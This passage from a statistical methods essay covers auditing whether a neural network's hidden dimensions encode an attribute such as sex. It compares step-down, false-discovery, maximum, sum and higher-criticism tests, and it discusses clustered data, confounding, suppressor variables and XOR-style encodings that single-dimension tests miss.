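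The argument requires that cut-offs not rise as dimensions are removed, which is automatic when the analyst reuses the shuffles. It also requires the cut-off for the independent dimensions to be correct even though other dimensions depend on sex. Westfall and Young guaranteed the second condition by assuming subset pivotality, which means that the joint distribution of the measures for the independent dimensions is the same whether or not other dimensions depend on the attribute. Romano and Wolf show that a correct cut-off is enough without this stronger assumption.

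For shuffled labels, *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) requires that shuffling not change the joint distribution of the measures for all the true null hypotheses. In an audit, this means that the dimensions that are each independent of sex must also be jointly independent of it. The lockstep example breaks this condition. The step-down version of the bootstrap by Olivares and colleagues doesn't need it, and controls the family-wise error rate in large samples under any dependence among the dimensions.

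Where the condition holds, a different threshold would add little power. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that, for a very large number of tests, no other single threshold has more power with the same error control. The proof assumes that few hypotheses are false and that the tests are dependent only within blocks, but hidden dimensions may violate either assumption.

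The table lists the difference in means between women and men, in standard errors, for five independent dimensions. The cut-offs come from the normal distribution. They would be lower if the dimensions were correlated, approaching 1.96 as the correlations approach 1.

| Dimension | Difference | p-value on its own | Step-down cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40 | 0.0007 | 2.57 (five left) | 0.01 |
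| 2 | 2.52 | 0.012 | 2.49 (four left) | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2.30 | 0.021 | 2.39 (three left) | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2.10 | 0.036 | not reached | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | not reached | 0.05 |

Only dimension 1 exceeds the first cut-off of 2.57. After dimension 1 is removed, the cut-off falls to 2.49, which dimension 2 exceeds. Dimension 3 does not reach the next cut-off of 2.39, so the procedure stops, and only dimensions 1 and 2 may be named.

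The gain can be larger in real data. Olivares and colleagues applied their step-down procedure to the activity of 45,101 genes in mouse liver, measured hourly for 48 hours. In the first round they named 4,052 genes whose activity varied with time, and in the second they added 502.

The last column of the table uses a different standard, the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false positives among the named dimensions. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, contrasts it with the family-wise error rate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests, and names every dimension up to that rank. In the example, it names dimensions 1 to 4.

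Correlation matters here too, because the guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg requires independent tests or a particular kind of positive dependence, as *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (2026) explains. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure works under any dependence. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/p, which is 2.3 for five dimensions and 8.9 for 4,096. In the example it names only dimension 1. The paper could not establish positive dependence for its own overlapping tests, so it presents its Benjamini-Hochberg results as empirical, and the same caution applies to tests of hidden dimensions.

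Step-down selection is better when each named dimension needs to be correct, for instance because an engineer will edit those dimensions. For a survey of a layer, an auditor may accept about 20 likely errors among 400 named dimensions. Hemerik also describes methods that give a lower bound on the number of real dependences in any set of dimensions, even one chosen after looking at the results. For example, an auditor could use these to report that at least 300 of a chosen 400 dimensions depend on sex, without claiming that any particular one does.

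### Scans, tokens and layers

All these methods can fail badly if the analyst treats scans rather than patients as independent. Shuffling labels scan by scan makes some patients female in one scan and male in another, so chance differences between groups look smaller than they are.

The error grows with the similarity between a patient's scans. With m scans per patient and a correlation of r between activations from the same patient, the true variance of a group mean is 1 + (m − 1)r times the variance the analyst assumes. For three scans and r = 0.8, the factor is 2.6, and a nominal 5 per cent test of a single dimension rejects a true null hypothesis about 22 per cent of the time. Among 4,096 such dimensions, about 28 would exceed the cut-off for the maximum by chance.

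The problem is worse for text because a document can contribute hundreds of activation vectors, one for each token (a word or word fragment). With 200 tokens per document and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is about 11, and the nominal 5 per cent test rejects about 55 per cent of the time.

To satisfy Romano and Wolf's condition, the analyst should shuffle labels across whole patients or documents, so that all the scans or tokens from one source receive the same new label. Averaging the vectors within each source first, as Askari and Golnari did for patients, leads to the same kind of test. If women tend to have more scans than men, the analyst should shuffle labels only among patients with the same number of scans.

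Even many tokens may provide little evidence if they come from few documents. With three documents by women and three by men, there are 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two groups doesn't change the size of a difference, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/20 = 0.1, even with a million tokens.

Some attributes vary within a document, such as whether a token belongs to a passage about a woman, so they have no document labels. Shuffling single tokens is invalid because neighbouring tokens have similar activations. Hill's test handles the same problem in time series by using one random multiplier for each block of consecutive observations, which preserves the dependence within the block. For text, the natural block is the document, so the approximation depends on having many documents.

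Testing several layers separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst tests 32 layers at 5 per cent each and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 81 per cent. Instead, the analyst can treat the layers as one long vector and take the maximum over all of it, using the same shuffle in every layer. Sharing the shuffle accounts for the overlap between layers, which arises because many networks carry activations forward with small changes.

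Even without any overlap, going from 4,096 dimensions to 131,072 raises the chi-square cut-off only from 19.1 to 25.7, which increases the smallest detectable difference in means by about 17 per cent. The same approach covers a search over training checkpoints or several attributes, provided that the maximum includes everything the analyst looked at. Picking the layer where a linear probe did best and then testing only that layer on the same patients would bring the problem back.

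### Confounding by diagnosis or topic

A dimension can depend on sex simply because it tracks something else that differs between women and men. Suppose a condition raises an activation by one standard deviation, and 60 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men have it. Among patients with the condition, and among those without it, the activation is unrelated to sex. Across all patients, women's average is still higher by d = 0.18, which is close to the smallest difference that a scan of 4,096 dimensions can detect with 2,000 patients. In text, topic can have the same effect if the documents by women and by men are about different subjects.

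This dimension's activation does help to predict sex, so naming it is not a false positive. Whether to adjust for diagnosis depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether sex can leak from a layer at all should not adjust for it. An auditor who wants to know whether the network represents sex beyond what the disease explains should instead test the null hypothesis that activations are independent of sex among patients with the same diagnosis.

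To test whether activations depend on sex within each diagnosis, the analyst shuffles the sex labels only among patients with the same diagnosis, which preserves the number of women and men with each condition. If the analyst measures each dimension's dependence on sex across all patients, a dimension that tracks the disease will still have a large value after every shuffle, which can hide a smaller dependence in another dimension. Subtracting each diagnosis group's mean from the activations before computing the measures avoids most of this problem.

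Strata soon become too small as conditions are added. The 14 conditions in the chest X-ray example allow 16,384 combinations, and a stratum with only one patient, or only women, is uninformative. A regression can adjust for many conditions at once. *Testing for the presence of significant covariates through conditional marginal regression* (2018) keeps a set of chosen covariates in the model, adds the remaining candidates one at a time, and tests the largest effect. In an audit, the attribute would be the response, the diagnoses would be the chosen covariates, and the hidden dimensions would be the candidates. The paper also combines the maximum with a sum, for cases where it is unknown whether few or many candidates matter. In its simulations, control of the family-wise error rate was adequate, including with heavily correlated candidates.

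*Conditional Marginal Test for High Dimensional Quantile Regression* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach from averages to quantiles and uses a multiplier bootstrap to set the cut-off. Testing quantiles could reveal a dimension that is related to age only among the oldest patients. These tests condition on the diagnoses but not on the other hidden dimensions, so two near-identical dimensions can both be named.

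Regression removes only the confounding that the model describes. If an activation responds to the square of a patient's age and the model includes only age itself, some confounding remains. Partial distance correlation adjusts for a third variable without assuming linear relationships, and *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation* gives both permutation and chi-square p-values for it. However, a partial distance correlation of zero is not equivalent to conditional independence, so the test can miss a real dependence or give a false positive. When each stratum has enough patients, shuffling within strata relies on fewer assumptions.

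## How does power change when the attribute is spread over many dimensions?

A maximum test can miss an attribute that a classifier could read accurately from the layer, because the test's power depends mainly on the strongest single dimension, not on the total information in the layer. A sum test adds up the dependence measures of all dimensions, so it responds to the total. Statisticians call a difference between groups sparse if it affects only a few dimensions and dense if it affects many slightly. The book *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) pairs maximum tests with sparse differences and sum tests with dense ones.

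### From effect size to z-score

Suppose that a layer has p independent dimensions with bell-shaped activations, and that the sample contains n/2 women and n/2 men. If we measure each activation in within-group standard deviations, the difference between the two group means has a standard error of 2/√n. Dividing the observed difference by this standard error gives a z-score, which varies with a standard deviation of 1 around

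d√n/2.

For d = 0.2 and 400 patients the expected z-score is 2, just above the usual cut-off of 1.96 for a single test.

A scan of the whole layer needs a higher cut-off. The probability that an unrelated dimension has a z-score above t falls roughly like e^(−t²/2). The largest of p such scores is therefore near t = √(2 log p), where p·e^(−t²/2) equals 1, or 4.1 for 4,096 dimensions. The exact 5 per cent cut-off for the largest absolute z-score is 4.37, the square root of the 19.1 in the chi-square formula. The maximum test detects a single dimension half the time when d is about 8.7/√n, or 0.28 with 1,000 patients.

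The same scaling applies to differences in spread or shape. Zhang and Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics*, compare the whole distribution of each variable between two groups. They prove that the power of their maximum test approaches 1 once the difference in a single variable exceeds a constant times √(log p/n). This result holds under any dependence between the variables, whereas their result for the sum test assumes weak dependence. Neither result covers differences that appear only in the joint distribution.

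### Two layers with the same number of dimensions

Suppose two layers each have 4,096 independent dimensions, and we record their activations for 1,000 patients. In one layer, every dimension differs slightly between women and men. In the other, one dimension differs by d = 0.3 and the rest are unrelated to sex.

For independent dimensions, the total separation between the groups is D = √(d₁² + … + dₚ²). An ideal classifier weights each dimension in proportion to its d, which puts the average scores of women and men D standard deviations apart. Its accuracy is Φ(D/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If D is 2 in the first layer, the ideal classifier is right 84 per cent of the time. If that separation is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each dimension has d = 2/√4,096, or about 0.031, and an expected z-score of only 0.49.

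Each dimension then has a probability of about 0.000054 of exceeding 4.37. Across 4,096 dimensions, the maximum test has 20 per cent power. A linear probe whose weights are the mean differences observed in these 1,000 patients would classify about 67 per cent of new patients correctly, so a fairly simple probe could use information that the maximum test usually misses.

The sum test adds up the squared z-scores. If the layer is independent of sex, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or 90.5, and the 5 per cent cut-off is about 4,246. A real difference raises the mean by nD²/4, however it is spread across the dimensions. In the evenly spread layer, the increase is 1,000, so the sum averages about 5,096. This is nearly eight standard deviations above the cut-off, and the power is almost 100 per cent.

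In the layer with one informative dimension, that dimension has an expected z-score of 4.74 and passes the cut-off about 65 per cent of the time. The sum rises by only 22.5, a quarter of its standard deviation, so the sum test's power is 8 per cent, barely above its false positive rate.

The table shows how many patients each test needs for 80 per cent power in the two layers.

| Layer | Maximum test | Sum test |
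|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 dimensions differ by d = 0.031 | about 4,200 | about 230 |
| One dimension differs by d = 0.3 | about 1,200 | about 10,200 |

In the layer where sex is spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the maximum test would detect fewer than two of them on average, even with 4,200 patients.

These figures are for mean differences measured by z-scores, which is equivalent to using Pearson's correlation. Distance correlation, which is nearly as sensitive to small shifts in means, gives similar results.

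### Spreading a fixed difference more thinly

In the next table, the total separation stays at D = 0.8 but is split equally among more and more dimensions. An ideal classifier can reach 66 per cent accuracy at this separation. The layer again has 4,096 independent dimensions, and there are 1,000 patients.

| Dimensions that differ | d in each | Expected z-score | Power of maximum test | Power of sum test |
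|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 12.6 | over 99% | 54% |
| 16 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 86% | 54% |
| 64 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 20% | 54% |
| 256 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 9% | 54% |
| 4,096 | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 7% | 54% |

The two tests have equal power when the attribute is spread over about 27 dimensions, less than 1 per cent of the layer. The maximum test can therefore be the less powerful of the two even when the attribute is confined to a small part of the layer.

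*Factor-Adjusted Location Tests for High-Dimensional Time Series* (2026) simulates the same kind of comparison for time series with 200 observations of 100 variables. It keeps the total size of the mean vector at 0.45 and spreads it over 1 to 100 variables. The maximum test is the most sensitive when very few variables have nonzero means, and it loses power as their number grows. The sum test's power changes much less and exceeds the maximum test's when a moderate number of variables have nonzero means.

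When only one dimension is informative, the gap between the maximum test and the sum-of-squares test widens as the number of dimensions, p, grows. In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) show that the maximum test needs a z-score of about √(2 log p), while the sum of squares needs one at least on the order of p^(1/4). For a million dimensions, these expressions equal about 5.3 and 32. But the sum of squares has the highest guaranteed power when only the total size of the signal is known, while for large p the maximum test has the highest guaranteed power when only the size of the largest signal is known.

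The sum test can find the single informative dimension with about 10,200 patients because the chance variation in the average distance correlation shrinks in proportion to 1/(n√p). A single dimension with distance correlation c adds c/p to the average, which exceeds the chance variation once n is large enough relative to √p. Shen and Dong show that the average tends to zero if the dependent dimensions are a vanishing share of the layer, but their conclusion that a test based on it is not consistent does not follow, because the chance variation shrinks too.

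### Detection boundaries

How weak can a signal be before every test fails? Yuri Ingster answered this in the 1990s for a large number of independent z-scores, and Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, worked out which tests reach the limit. Their model has two parameters, given here in the notation of a layer with p dimensions:

- The number of informative dimensions is k = p^(1−β), so a larger β means fewer of them. With 4,096 dimensions, β = 1/2 means 64 informative dimensions and β = 3/4 means 8.
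- Every informative dimension has the same expected z-score, μ = √(2r log p). At r = 1, the signal is as large as the largest value that noise typically produces.

For a given β, the detection boundary is the smallest r at which some test can separate signal from noise almost without error as p grows. Below that value, even the best test does no better than guessing in the limit.

The boundary for the maximum test follows from a short argument. The largest of k informative z-scores is about μ + √(2 log k), and it has to exceed the largest noise value, √(2 log p). Since log k = (1 − β) log p, the condition is √r + √(1 − β) > 1, or

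r > (1 − √(1 − β))².

When β is at least 3/4, no test can do better than the maximum test. When β is between 1/2 and 3/4, the optimal boundary is lower, at r = β − 1/2. For example, if 28 of 4,096 dimensions are informative, β is 0.6. The optimal boundary is then r = 0.10, or a z-score of 1.3, while the maximum test's boundary is r = 0.135, or a z-score of 1.5.

Below β = 1/2, the signals can be so weak that they need a different scale. Arias-Castro and Wang (2015), in *The Sparse Poisson Means Model*, give the boundary as μ = p^(β/2 − 1/4), or equivalently kμ² ≈ √p. They prove this for counts with large enough means and note that it matches the result for normal variables. A chi-square test, which is a sum test, reaches the boundary. In their simulations with a million counts, the maximum test had hardly any power in this regime.

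| Informative dimensions out of 4,096 | β | Smallest detectable z-score for large p | Test that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 3/4 to 1 | (1 − √(1 − β))√(2 log p) | Maximum test |
| 8 to 64 | 1/2 to 3/4 | √((2β − 1) log p) | Higher criticism |
| 64 to 4,096 | 0 to 1/2 | about p^(β/2 − 1/4) | Sum test |

The formulas describe the limit of very large p and are optimistic for a layer of ordinary size. With 64 informative dimensions, the formulas give a threshold z-score of 1.2 for the maximum test. In the calculation above, however, the test had a power of only 20 per cent at a z-score of 1.6 in 64 dimensions, and it would need a z-score of about 2.0 to reach 50 per cent.

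Donoho and Jin prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, used to test whether there is any signal at all, has the same boundary as the maximum test. Ingster, Tsybakov and Verzelen (2010), in *Detection boundary in sparse regression*, extend the boundaries beyond two-group comparisons to a response that is a weighted sum of a few predictors plus noise, even with more predictors than observations. Age could be such a response, with activations as the predictors. However, their exact boundary requires k log p to be much smaller than √n. With p = 4,096 dimensions and n = 1,000 patients, this allows only k = 1 or 2 informative dimensions.

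### Counting moderately large values

Higher criticism, the test that reaches the boundary in the middle range, checks for an excess of moderately small p-values. The name comes from a story in John Tukey's 1976 lecture notes. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 5 per cent level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5.

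Tukey proposed measuring the excess of significant results in standard deviations. Donoho and Jin extend this by trying every significance level up to some limit, usually one half, and keeping the largest excess. If p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value, the statistic is the largest value of

√p (i/p − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).

For 4,096 independent dimensions, chance produces about 41 p-values below 0.01, with a standard deviation of 6.4. If 70 dimensions fall below 0.01, the excess is 4.6 standard deviations, even if no single z-score comes near 4.37.

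When the signal is weak, with r below 1/4, the excess is clearest among z-scores beyond 2μ, where μ is the expected z-score of an informative dimension. Few informative dimensions have z-scores that large, but noise becomes rare even faster as the threshold rises. When r is above 1/4, the clearest evidence lies near √(2 log p), the range the maximum test also uses.

The smallest p-values can make the statistic extremely large by chance alone, so Donoho and Jin suggest a modified version that ignores p-values below 1/p. Their later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015), reports simulations with 5,000 independent tests in which the 5 per cent cut-off was 4.73 for the original statistic and 3.22 for the modified one. An excess of 4.6 standard deviations would be significant only with the modified version.

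Higher criticism can show that a layer depends on sex without showing which dimensions do. Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that in the middle range, the smallest p-values most often belong to dimensions with no signal. An engineer who edited the dimensions with the smallest p-values would therefore mostly edit dimensions that don't depend on sex.

The advantage may also require far more dimensions than a layer has. A signal of r = 0.05 carried by √p dimensions is above the boundary, but Donoho and Jin calculate that even with ten billion tests, the expected excess at the best threshold is 2.3 standard deviations, below the approximate cut-off of 2.5.

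Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, also warn that very slight correlations between p-values can give higher criticism far too many false positives if its cut-off assumes independence. Donoho and Jin's 2015 review applies higher criticism to 3,571 genes from 38 patients with two types of leukaemia. The p-value was about 0.00005 under a normal model with independent genes and about 0.01 when they shuffled each gene separately. Shuffling this way also removes the correlations among genes, while shuffling the patients' labels would preserve them.

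### Signals of unequal strength

Li and Fithian argue that it is unrealistic to assume all informative dimensions are equally strong, and the case against the maximum test in the middle range rests on this assumption. If strengths vary, a few dimensions will be much stronger than the rest, and the maximum test needs only one of them.

Suppose the expected z-scores of the k informative dimensions are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. An observed z-score from such a dimension is then normal with variance 1 + τ², and it exceeds √(2 log p) with a probability of roughly p^(−1/(1+τ²)). τ has to exceed √(β/(1 − β)), which is 1.22 at β = 0.6, for at least one of the k = p^(1−β) informative dimensions to pass that threshold. Arias-Castro and colleagues proved that no test can detect the attribute at a smaller τ when β is above 1/2, so with normally distributed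 strengths the maximum test is as good as higher criticism in this range.

Li and Fithian prove more generally that the maximum test reaches the optimal boundary if β is above 1/2 and the distribution of strengths has tails that are at least as heavy as the normal distribution's and fall off regularly enough. The modified version of higher criticism can fail badly when the tails are very heavy, because it discards the smallest p-values, which contain the evidence.

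They also simulated 50,000 tests with signal strengths drawn from a double-exponential distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. When fewer than about 220 tests carried a signal, the maximum test and the original higher criticism had very similar power. When about 1,900 or more carried a signal, the sum test was best and the maximum test was weakest. They observe that when higher criticism beats the maximum test, the signals are probably dense enough for a sum test to do better than both.

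Variation in strength also raises the maximum test's power in the evenly spread layer, but the sum test remains more powerful. If the 4,096 values of d come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.031, D is still about 2, and the maximum test's power rises from 20 to 31 per cent. With a double-exponential distribution of the same standard deviation, it rises to 59 per cent. The sum test's power stays close to 100 per cent in both cases.

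The choice between the tests therefore depends on how networks distribute attributes among their dimensions, which has to be measured. Combined tests, such as the one in *Rank-based Maxsum test for high dimensional regression coefficient* (2026), remove the need to choose in advance. The calculations so far assume independent dimensions, but when dimensions are correlated, both tests can miss a linear signal.

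### Simulated data and cancer patients

Shen and Dong compared the maximum test with a whole-vector test and with the average test, a sum test that averages the distance correlations. In one set of simulations, a response depended on five variables, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. Using 100 observations, they added irrelevant variables until there were 1,000 variables in total for a linear relationship and 100 for two nonlinear ones. The maximum test had nearly perfect power, followed by the average test and then the whole-vector test. All three lost power as irrelevant variables were added, but the maximum test lost the least.

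This set-up suits the maximum test. In the linear case, the variable with the largest weight accounts for 68 per cent of the response's variance, so its correlation with the response is 0.83. A correlation that large is easy to detect among 1,000 variables with 100 observations.

Another set of simulations increased the number of dependent dimensions from 1 to 10. In the linear version, X and Y each had 50 dimensions, with only 20 observations, and each dependent dimension of Y was an exact copy of a dimension of X. In the other version, X and Y each had 30 dimensions, with 100 observations, and each dependent dimension of Y was a sine function of a dimension of X. The maximum test again had the most power, although all three tests eventually reached 100 per cent. Each new dependent dimension was as strong as the first, so the total signal grew with their number. Neither set of simulations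 included a case with many weak signals, where the average test should do best.

Shen and Dong's results were more mixed on their cancer data, which cover 318 peptide levels in 98 people, only 10 of whom had pancreatic cancer. Based on an earlier study, they expected a dependence in all 11 comparisons. With the chi-square formula, the maximum test detected eight and missed three, all involving pancreatic cancer. The table below gives the p-values for those three, with p-values from 100 shuffles in a separate column.

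| Comparison | People | Maximum, formula | Maximum, shuffled | Average, formula | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer and everyone else | 98 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Pancreatic and colorectal cancer | 34 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Pancreatic and ovarian cancer | 38 | 0.31 | 0.02 | under 0.001 | 0.005 |

The average test distinguished pancreatic patients from everyone else, but the maximum test narrowly failed to, even with shuffling. This is what we would expect if pancreatic cancer slightly changes many peptides. In the comparison between pancreatic and colorectal cancer, the average test found no sign of a difference, while the maximum test came close to significance. Shen and Dong suggest that very few peptides differ between these two cancers.

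The average test's p-values are less reliable than the maximum test's because their formula assumes independent peptides. Correlation makes the maximum test's formula conservative, but it makes the formula for a sum or an average give too many false positives. Positively correlated terms tend to be large together, so the sum varies more than the formula allows. In the earlier example of 512 distinct dimensions, each repeated eight times, the corresponding formula for the sum of squared z-scores has a false positive rate of about 27 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for the maximum. An auditor who applies a sum test to hidden dimensions should therefore use shuffled labels to set the cut-off.

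## Which joint dependences leave no trace in single dimensions?

The maximum test and the sum test both measure one hidden dimension at a time. If no single dimension depends on the attribute, more patients will not help either test. Linear encodings always leave at least a weak trace in some dimension, but some nonlinear encodings leave none.

### Linear encodings

Suppose we rescale the attribute A and every hidden dimension to have mean 0 and variance 1. Let r be the vector of correlations r₁, …, rₚ between the dimensions and A, and let Σ be the correlation matrix of the dimensions. The linear predictor of A with the smallest mean squared error has weights Σ⁻¹r. If every correlation in r is zero, so is every weight, and the best linear prediction is the same for every patient.

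*LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for erasing attributes from activations, proves more generally that every dimension has zero covariance with A exactly when no linear predictor of A does better than a constant under any convex loss. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, which most probes use in training. Under a convex loss, giving every woman the women's average score never increases the average loss among women, and the same holds for men. If all the covariances are zero, a linear predictor's average score is the same for women and men, so giving everyone that score does at least as well as the predictor.

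When a linear probe does work, we can calculate how large the largest correlation must be. Let R² be the share of the attribute's variance that the best linear predictor explains, and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. This is the smallest variance of any weighted sum of the rescaled dimensions whose squared weights add up to 1. Then

R² = rᵀΣ⁻¹r ≤ (r₁² + … + rₚ²)/λ ≤ p · max rⱼ²/λ,

and therefore

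max |rⱼ| ≥ √(R²λ/p).

If some dimensions are exact combinations of others, λ is zero, and the analyst should drop the redundant ones before applying the bound.

The bound is low when the layer has many dimensions or when λ is small. For 4,096 uncorrelated dimensions, λ is 1, and an R² of 0.5 requires at least one correlation of 0.011 or more. The evenly spread layer in the previous section also had an R² of 0.5, and each of its correlations was 0.016. Correlations this small can go undetected in a modest sample, but a large enough sample would reveal them.

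### Signals hidden by shared noise

A small λ means some dimensions nearly duplicate each other, so a probe can use one to cancel the noise in another. In the earlier example, a probe does this to recover A exactly from X₁ = A + U and X₂ = U, where U is noise independent of sex. Let A be +1 for women and −1 for men, with both equally common, and let U have a standard deviation of 30. The correlation between X₁ and A is only 1/√901, or 0.033. If the other 4,094 dimensions are independent noise, the methods need very different numbers of patients.

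| Method | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Least-squares probe on all 4,096 dimensions | 4,097 to recover A exactly |
| Maximum test | about 17,000 for 50% power |
| Sum test | about 136,000 for 50% power |

The sum test does worst because only one dimension depends on sex.

The correlation with A could be smaller still. The correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 0.9994, so λ is about 0.00056 and the bound for the pair is 0.017. If the network split the signal evenly, with X₁ = U + A/2 and X₂ = U − A/2, the difference would still equal A, but each dimension's correlation with A would be exactly at the bound. The maximum test would then need about 49,000 patients.

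*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses pairs like this. X₂ is a suppressor variable, meaning it is unrelated to the target but improves prediction by removing noise from another variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may still need a patient's age to interpret the reading. The paper adds that suppressors are common in real data sets and that lighting could be one in images.

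The noise does not have to cancel exactly. In the general model used by Wilming and colleagues, the noise in X₁ and X₂ is normal with correlation c. If the groups differ by d in X₁ but not in X₂, the best linear combination separates them by d/√(1 − c²). The next table uses d = 0.1.

| Noise correlation c | Separation of the groups | Accuracy of the best linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 52% |
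| 0.9 | 0.23 | 55% |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 64% |
| 0.999 | 2.24 | 87% |

With 2,000 patients and 4,096 dimensions, the maximum test has a power of about 7 per cent in every row, because X₁ alone is equally informative in each.

### Why the list of flagged dimensions can be incomplete

Even when the maximum test correctly rejects, it can fail to flag a dimension that matters a great deal to a linear predictor. The same problem arises in variable selection, where statisticians look for the few predictors that affect a response. Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, propose ranking predictors by their individual correlations with the response and keeping the top ones. They prove that this retains all the important predictors under certain conditions, and they also show by simulation how it can fail. In one of their examples, the response is

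Y = 5X₁ + 5X₂ + 5X₃ − 10.6X₄ + error.

X₄ has a correlation of 0.71 with every other predictor, and the others have correlations of 0.5 with one another. X₄ has the largest coefficient, but its direct effect on Y cancels the effect it shares with X₁, X₂ and X₃, so its correlation with Y is zero. All the variables are normal, so X₄ is independent of Y, and distance correlation would not detect it either.

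Fan and Lv simulated 200 data sets for each sample size. With 1,000 predictors and 20, 50 or 70 observations, the ranking never kept all four important predictors. With 100 predictors and 70 observations, it kept all four in 74 per cent of the data sets, but it kept 70 of the 100 predictors, so X₄ would usually have been included by chance. An iterative version, which fits the selected predictors and then looks for others that correlate with the residuals, found all four every time.

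How much it matters that the test misses X₄ depends on how the list of correlated dimensions is used. X₁, X₂ and X₃ together explain about 24 per cent of the variance of Y, and adding X₄ raises this to 97 per cent, so an analyst who used the list to learn how the network encodes Y would miss most of the explanation. An engineer who deleted X₁, X₂ and X₃ would still remove all linear information about Y, because every remaining predictor is uncorrelated with Y and no linear combination of them can predict it. In general, deleting every dimension correlated with Y removes any linear encoding of it, provided the test has found them all.

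*A note on marginal correlation based screening* (Dutta and Roy, 2017) gives an example in which the response is −0.8X₁ + 12.8X₃ plus error, and the correlation between predictors falls by a factor of four with each step along the list. X₁ is uncorrelated with the response even though it helps determine it. X₂ has a coefficient of zero but a correlation of 0.23 with the response. In each simulation, Dutta and Roy kept the top half of the predictors, ranked by marginal correlation. This dropped X₁ in 56 per cent of samples of 50 and 62 per cent of samples of 1,000, so more data did not help.

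In their second example, four important predictors correlate with the response, but every irrelevant predictor correlates with it four times as strongly. With 1,000 observations and 2,000 predictors, each of the four fell outside the top half of the ranking at least 96 per cent of the time. An auditor who examined only the most strongly correlated dimensions could likewise miss important ones, even if the test had also flagged the weaker dimensions.

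*Revisiting Marginal Regression* (2009) shows that, without noise, this kind of ranking identifies exactly the right predictors if and only if a condition called faithfulness holds. In essence, every important predictor must correlate more strongly with the response than every unimportant one. Exact cancellation requires finely tuned coefficients, such as the 10.6 in Fan and Lv's example, so it is unlikely to happen by accident. Near-cancellation is more plausible, and no single sample size is large enough for every case. *On the support recovery of marginal regression* (2019) calculates how correlated the predictors can be before the ranking fails.

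Methods that erase an attribute are designed to produce zero correlations, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover the attribute.

### Exclusive-or

The simplest encoding that leaves no trace in single dimensions is XOR, in which sex depends on whether two binary activations are equal. The four combinations in the table are equally likely.

| X₁ | X₂ | Sex | X₁ + X₂ |
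|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Male | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Female | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Female | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Male | 2 |

Each activation alone is independent of sex, so every measure of dependence between sex and a single activation is zero in the population.

Shen and Dong simulated this encoding 1,000 times with 100 observations each. At the 5 per cent level, the whole-vector test rejected every time, the maximum test 4.6 per cent of the time and the average test 4.8 per cent of the time. The last two rates are about what false positives alone would produce. Using larger samples or replacing distance correlation with the Hilbert-Schmidt criterion did not change the results.

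The whole-vector test succeeds because it measures straight-line distances in the plane of the two activations. Two patients of opposite sex always differ in exactly one activation, so they are 1 apart. Two patients of the same sex either match, at distance 0, or differ in both activations, at distance √2, averaging 0.71. If we instead added the distances in the two activations, same-sex patients would be 0 or 2 apart, averaging 1, the same as opposite-sex patients. A sum test loses the information in the same way. The simulation had no irrelevant dimensions, so it doesn't show how well a whole-vector test would detect one such pair of activations in a layer of thousands.

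This can also happen with continuous activations. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each have a standard normal distribution in both sexes, but their correlation is 0.6 in women and −0.6 in men. Neither activation alone is informative about sex. The best classifier predicts "woman" when the two have the same sign and is right 70 per cent of the time.

Olivares and colleagues describe the general case using copulas, which specify how variables depend on one another once each is reduced to its ranks. The copula and the distributions of the single dimensions together determine the distribution of the whole vector. For continuous activations, a dependence on sex leaves no trace in single dimensions exactly when women's and men's activations differ only in their copula.

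Measures that compare only averages also miss some dependences that do leave a trace in single dimensions. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Variable Screening via Conditional Martingale Difference Divergence*, consider a response Y = X₁X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent and X₂ has mean zero. The average of Y is then zero for every value of X₁, so a measure based on that average detects nothing in X₁. If the magnitude of X₁ varies, the spread of Y varies with it, and distance correlation can detect that with enough data. If X₁ and X₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, Y is independent of each, and the example becomes XOR.

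### Parity of many dimensions

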